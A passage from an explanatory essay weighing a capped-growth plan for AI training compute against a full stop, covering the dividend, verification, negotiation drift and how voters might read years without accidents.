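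But people would need the dividend more under Plan A. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. Under a shutdown, most people would presumably keep their wages and not have to rely on politicians to replace them, which some voters would surely prefer. The dividend also depends on very fast growth. The AI Futures Project estimates that the average person's real wealth would rise about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year. If the economy grew at close to its usual rate, there would be far less to distribute.

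The dividend is a weaker argument for a growth cap on training runs. The money comes from letting AI and robots spread through the economy, and governments could allow that while holding the largest training run at a fixed size. They could auction permits to run existing models and pay out the proceeds, though these permits would probably raise less than permits for the stronger models a growth cap would allow.

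Kokotajlo says it is only a guess that Plan A is more feasible and stable, and that he might switch to something like Plan S if that proved more feasible. His group asked many people about the politics and heard varied opinions. He thinks people in Washington understand what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. The group has run about ten role-playing exercises based on Plan A, but the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China already wanted such a deal. The group can therefore use the exercises to explore how the two countries might work out the details, but not whether slower growth would attract more support than a stop.

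Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as doubting that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems researching safety together would probably reach wrong answers. Soares thinks Plan A might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. On this view, slower growth would be useful mainly as a route to a full stop. An agreement designed for this purpose would need a clear procedure for stopping, and companies that had accepted it as an alternative to a stop might feel deceived.

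Making a plan milder does little to win over people who doubt the danger. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin, because he doesn't share its assumptions about what superintelligence could do. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose such a plan. He also lists critics who call Plan A much too fast and others who call it much too slow. A growth cap could therefore lose some supporters of a stop without gaining many people who want no limit.

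### The case for stopping

Some supporters of a stop think it would be easier to agree on and enforce. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody can observe from outside how fast AI is improving itself, because a data center training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

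A growth cap on training compute is easier to measure than a limit on self-improvement, but inspectors still need to know what the chips are doing. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on ways to verify this without exposing a company's secrets. They warn that unless verification technology improves, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. If governments couldn't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, a shutdown might be the only limit they could agree on.

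The advantage of a clear line depends on what governments stop. A shutdown of large data centers would be visible from outside, but a freeze on the size of training runs would not, because the same data centers would keep serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need almost the same access to verify a freeze as to verify a growth cap.

A growth schedule also invites bargaining. Suppose negotiators begin with a cap of 0.2 OOM a year and raise the rate by 0.05 OOM each year to satisfy the companies. After five years, the limit is 3.2 times what the original schedule allowed. By the tenth year, the rate is 0.65 OOM, almost the recent trend, and the limit is about 180 times what the original schedule allowed. Each concession looks like a small technical adjustment. Companies could lobby against a freeze too, but everyone would recognise the first increase in the frozen limit as a change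 of policy.

Growth would also strengthen the developers, who have the most to gain from ending the limit. Those that keep improving their models attract more customers and investors, and can spend more on lobbying. Under Plan A, citizens would also have a financial interest in the number of permits, and might press for the number that brought in the most money even if it wasn't the safest. But companies that earn good profits within a limit could lose them if it collapsed, so growth could also create supporters for an agreement.

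A mild cap could also use up support that a stricter cap needs, because legislators who had passed the mild one might consider the problem solved and move on. That would be a serious loss if the dangerous level were close to today's models, or if safety research needed several decades. It would matter less if the mild cap gave regulators experience and made them readier to impose a strict one later.

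People also sometimes accept large sacrifices for a cause they think is great. Astral Codex Ten promotes Plan A by asking what it would take for Americans to remember the arrival of advanced AI alongside the American Revolution and D-Day. That appeal is based on pride rather than on how little people would have to sacrifice, and advocates of a full stop could make it at least as naturally. No evidence yet shows which approach would persuade more voters.

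### If nothing bad happens

If governments stop AI development and no disaster follows, voters may decide that the danger was imaginary. Advocates of the halt would then find it harder to get support for another one, even if the first had prevented an accident. A growth cap has the same problem, though new models would keep appearing under it, and people might see from them that the technology was becoming more dangerous.

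A few years without a serious accident are weak evidence that AI development is safe. Suppose the advocates of limits are right, and the chance of a serious accident each year is 10% without a limit, 5% under a growth cap and 2% under a freeze. The chance of three years without an accident is then 73% with no limit, 86% under the cap and 94% under the freeze. If the danger is imaginary, the chance is 100% in every case. Three accident-free years under a freeze are therefore almost as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so voters would be mistaken to take them as proof of safety. Three such years under a growth cap are slightly better evidence that the advocates exaggerated, because the cap prevents fewer accidents.

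Advocates can lose credibility even if no halt takes place. Since the 2023 letter, developers have trained models with many times GPT-4's compute, and no catastrophe has followed. According to Mowshowitz, a common objection to Plan A is that people have warned of disaster for years and everything has been fine so far. A growth cap might give its advocates more chances to answer this objection, because each larger model would produce new test results. But if those results were reassuring every year, pressure to loosen the cap would grow.

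An accident would not necessarily restore support for a growth cap. After a serious failure under the cap, some people would call for a freeze, and others would say the cap had failed and governments should abandon it. Advocates could prepare for both reactions by stating at the start which abilities they expect new models to have, what kinds of failure the cap should prevent, and what evidence would persuade them to relax it.
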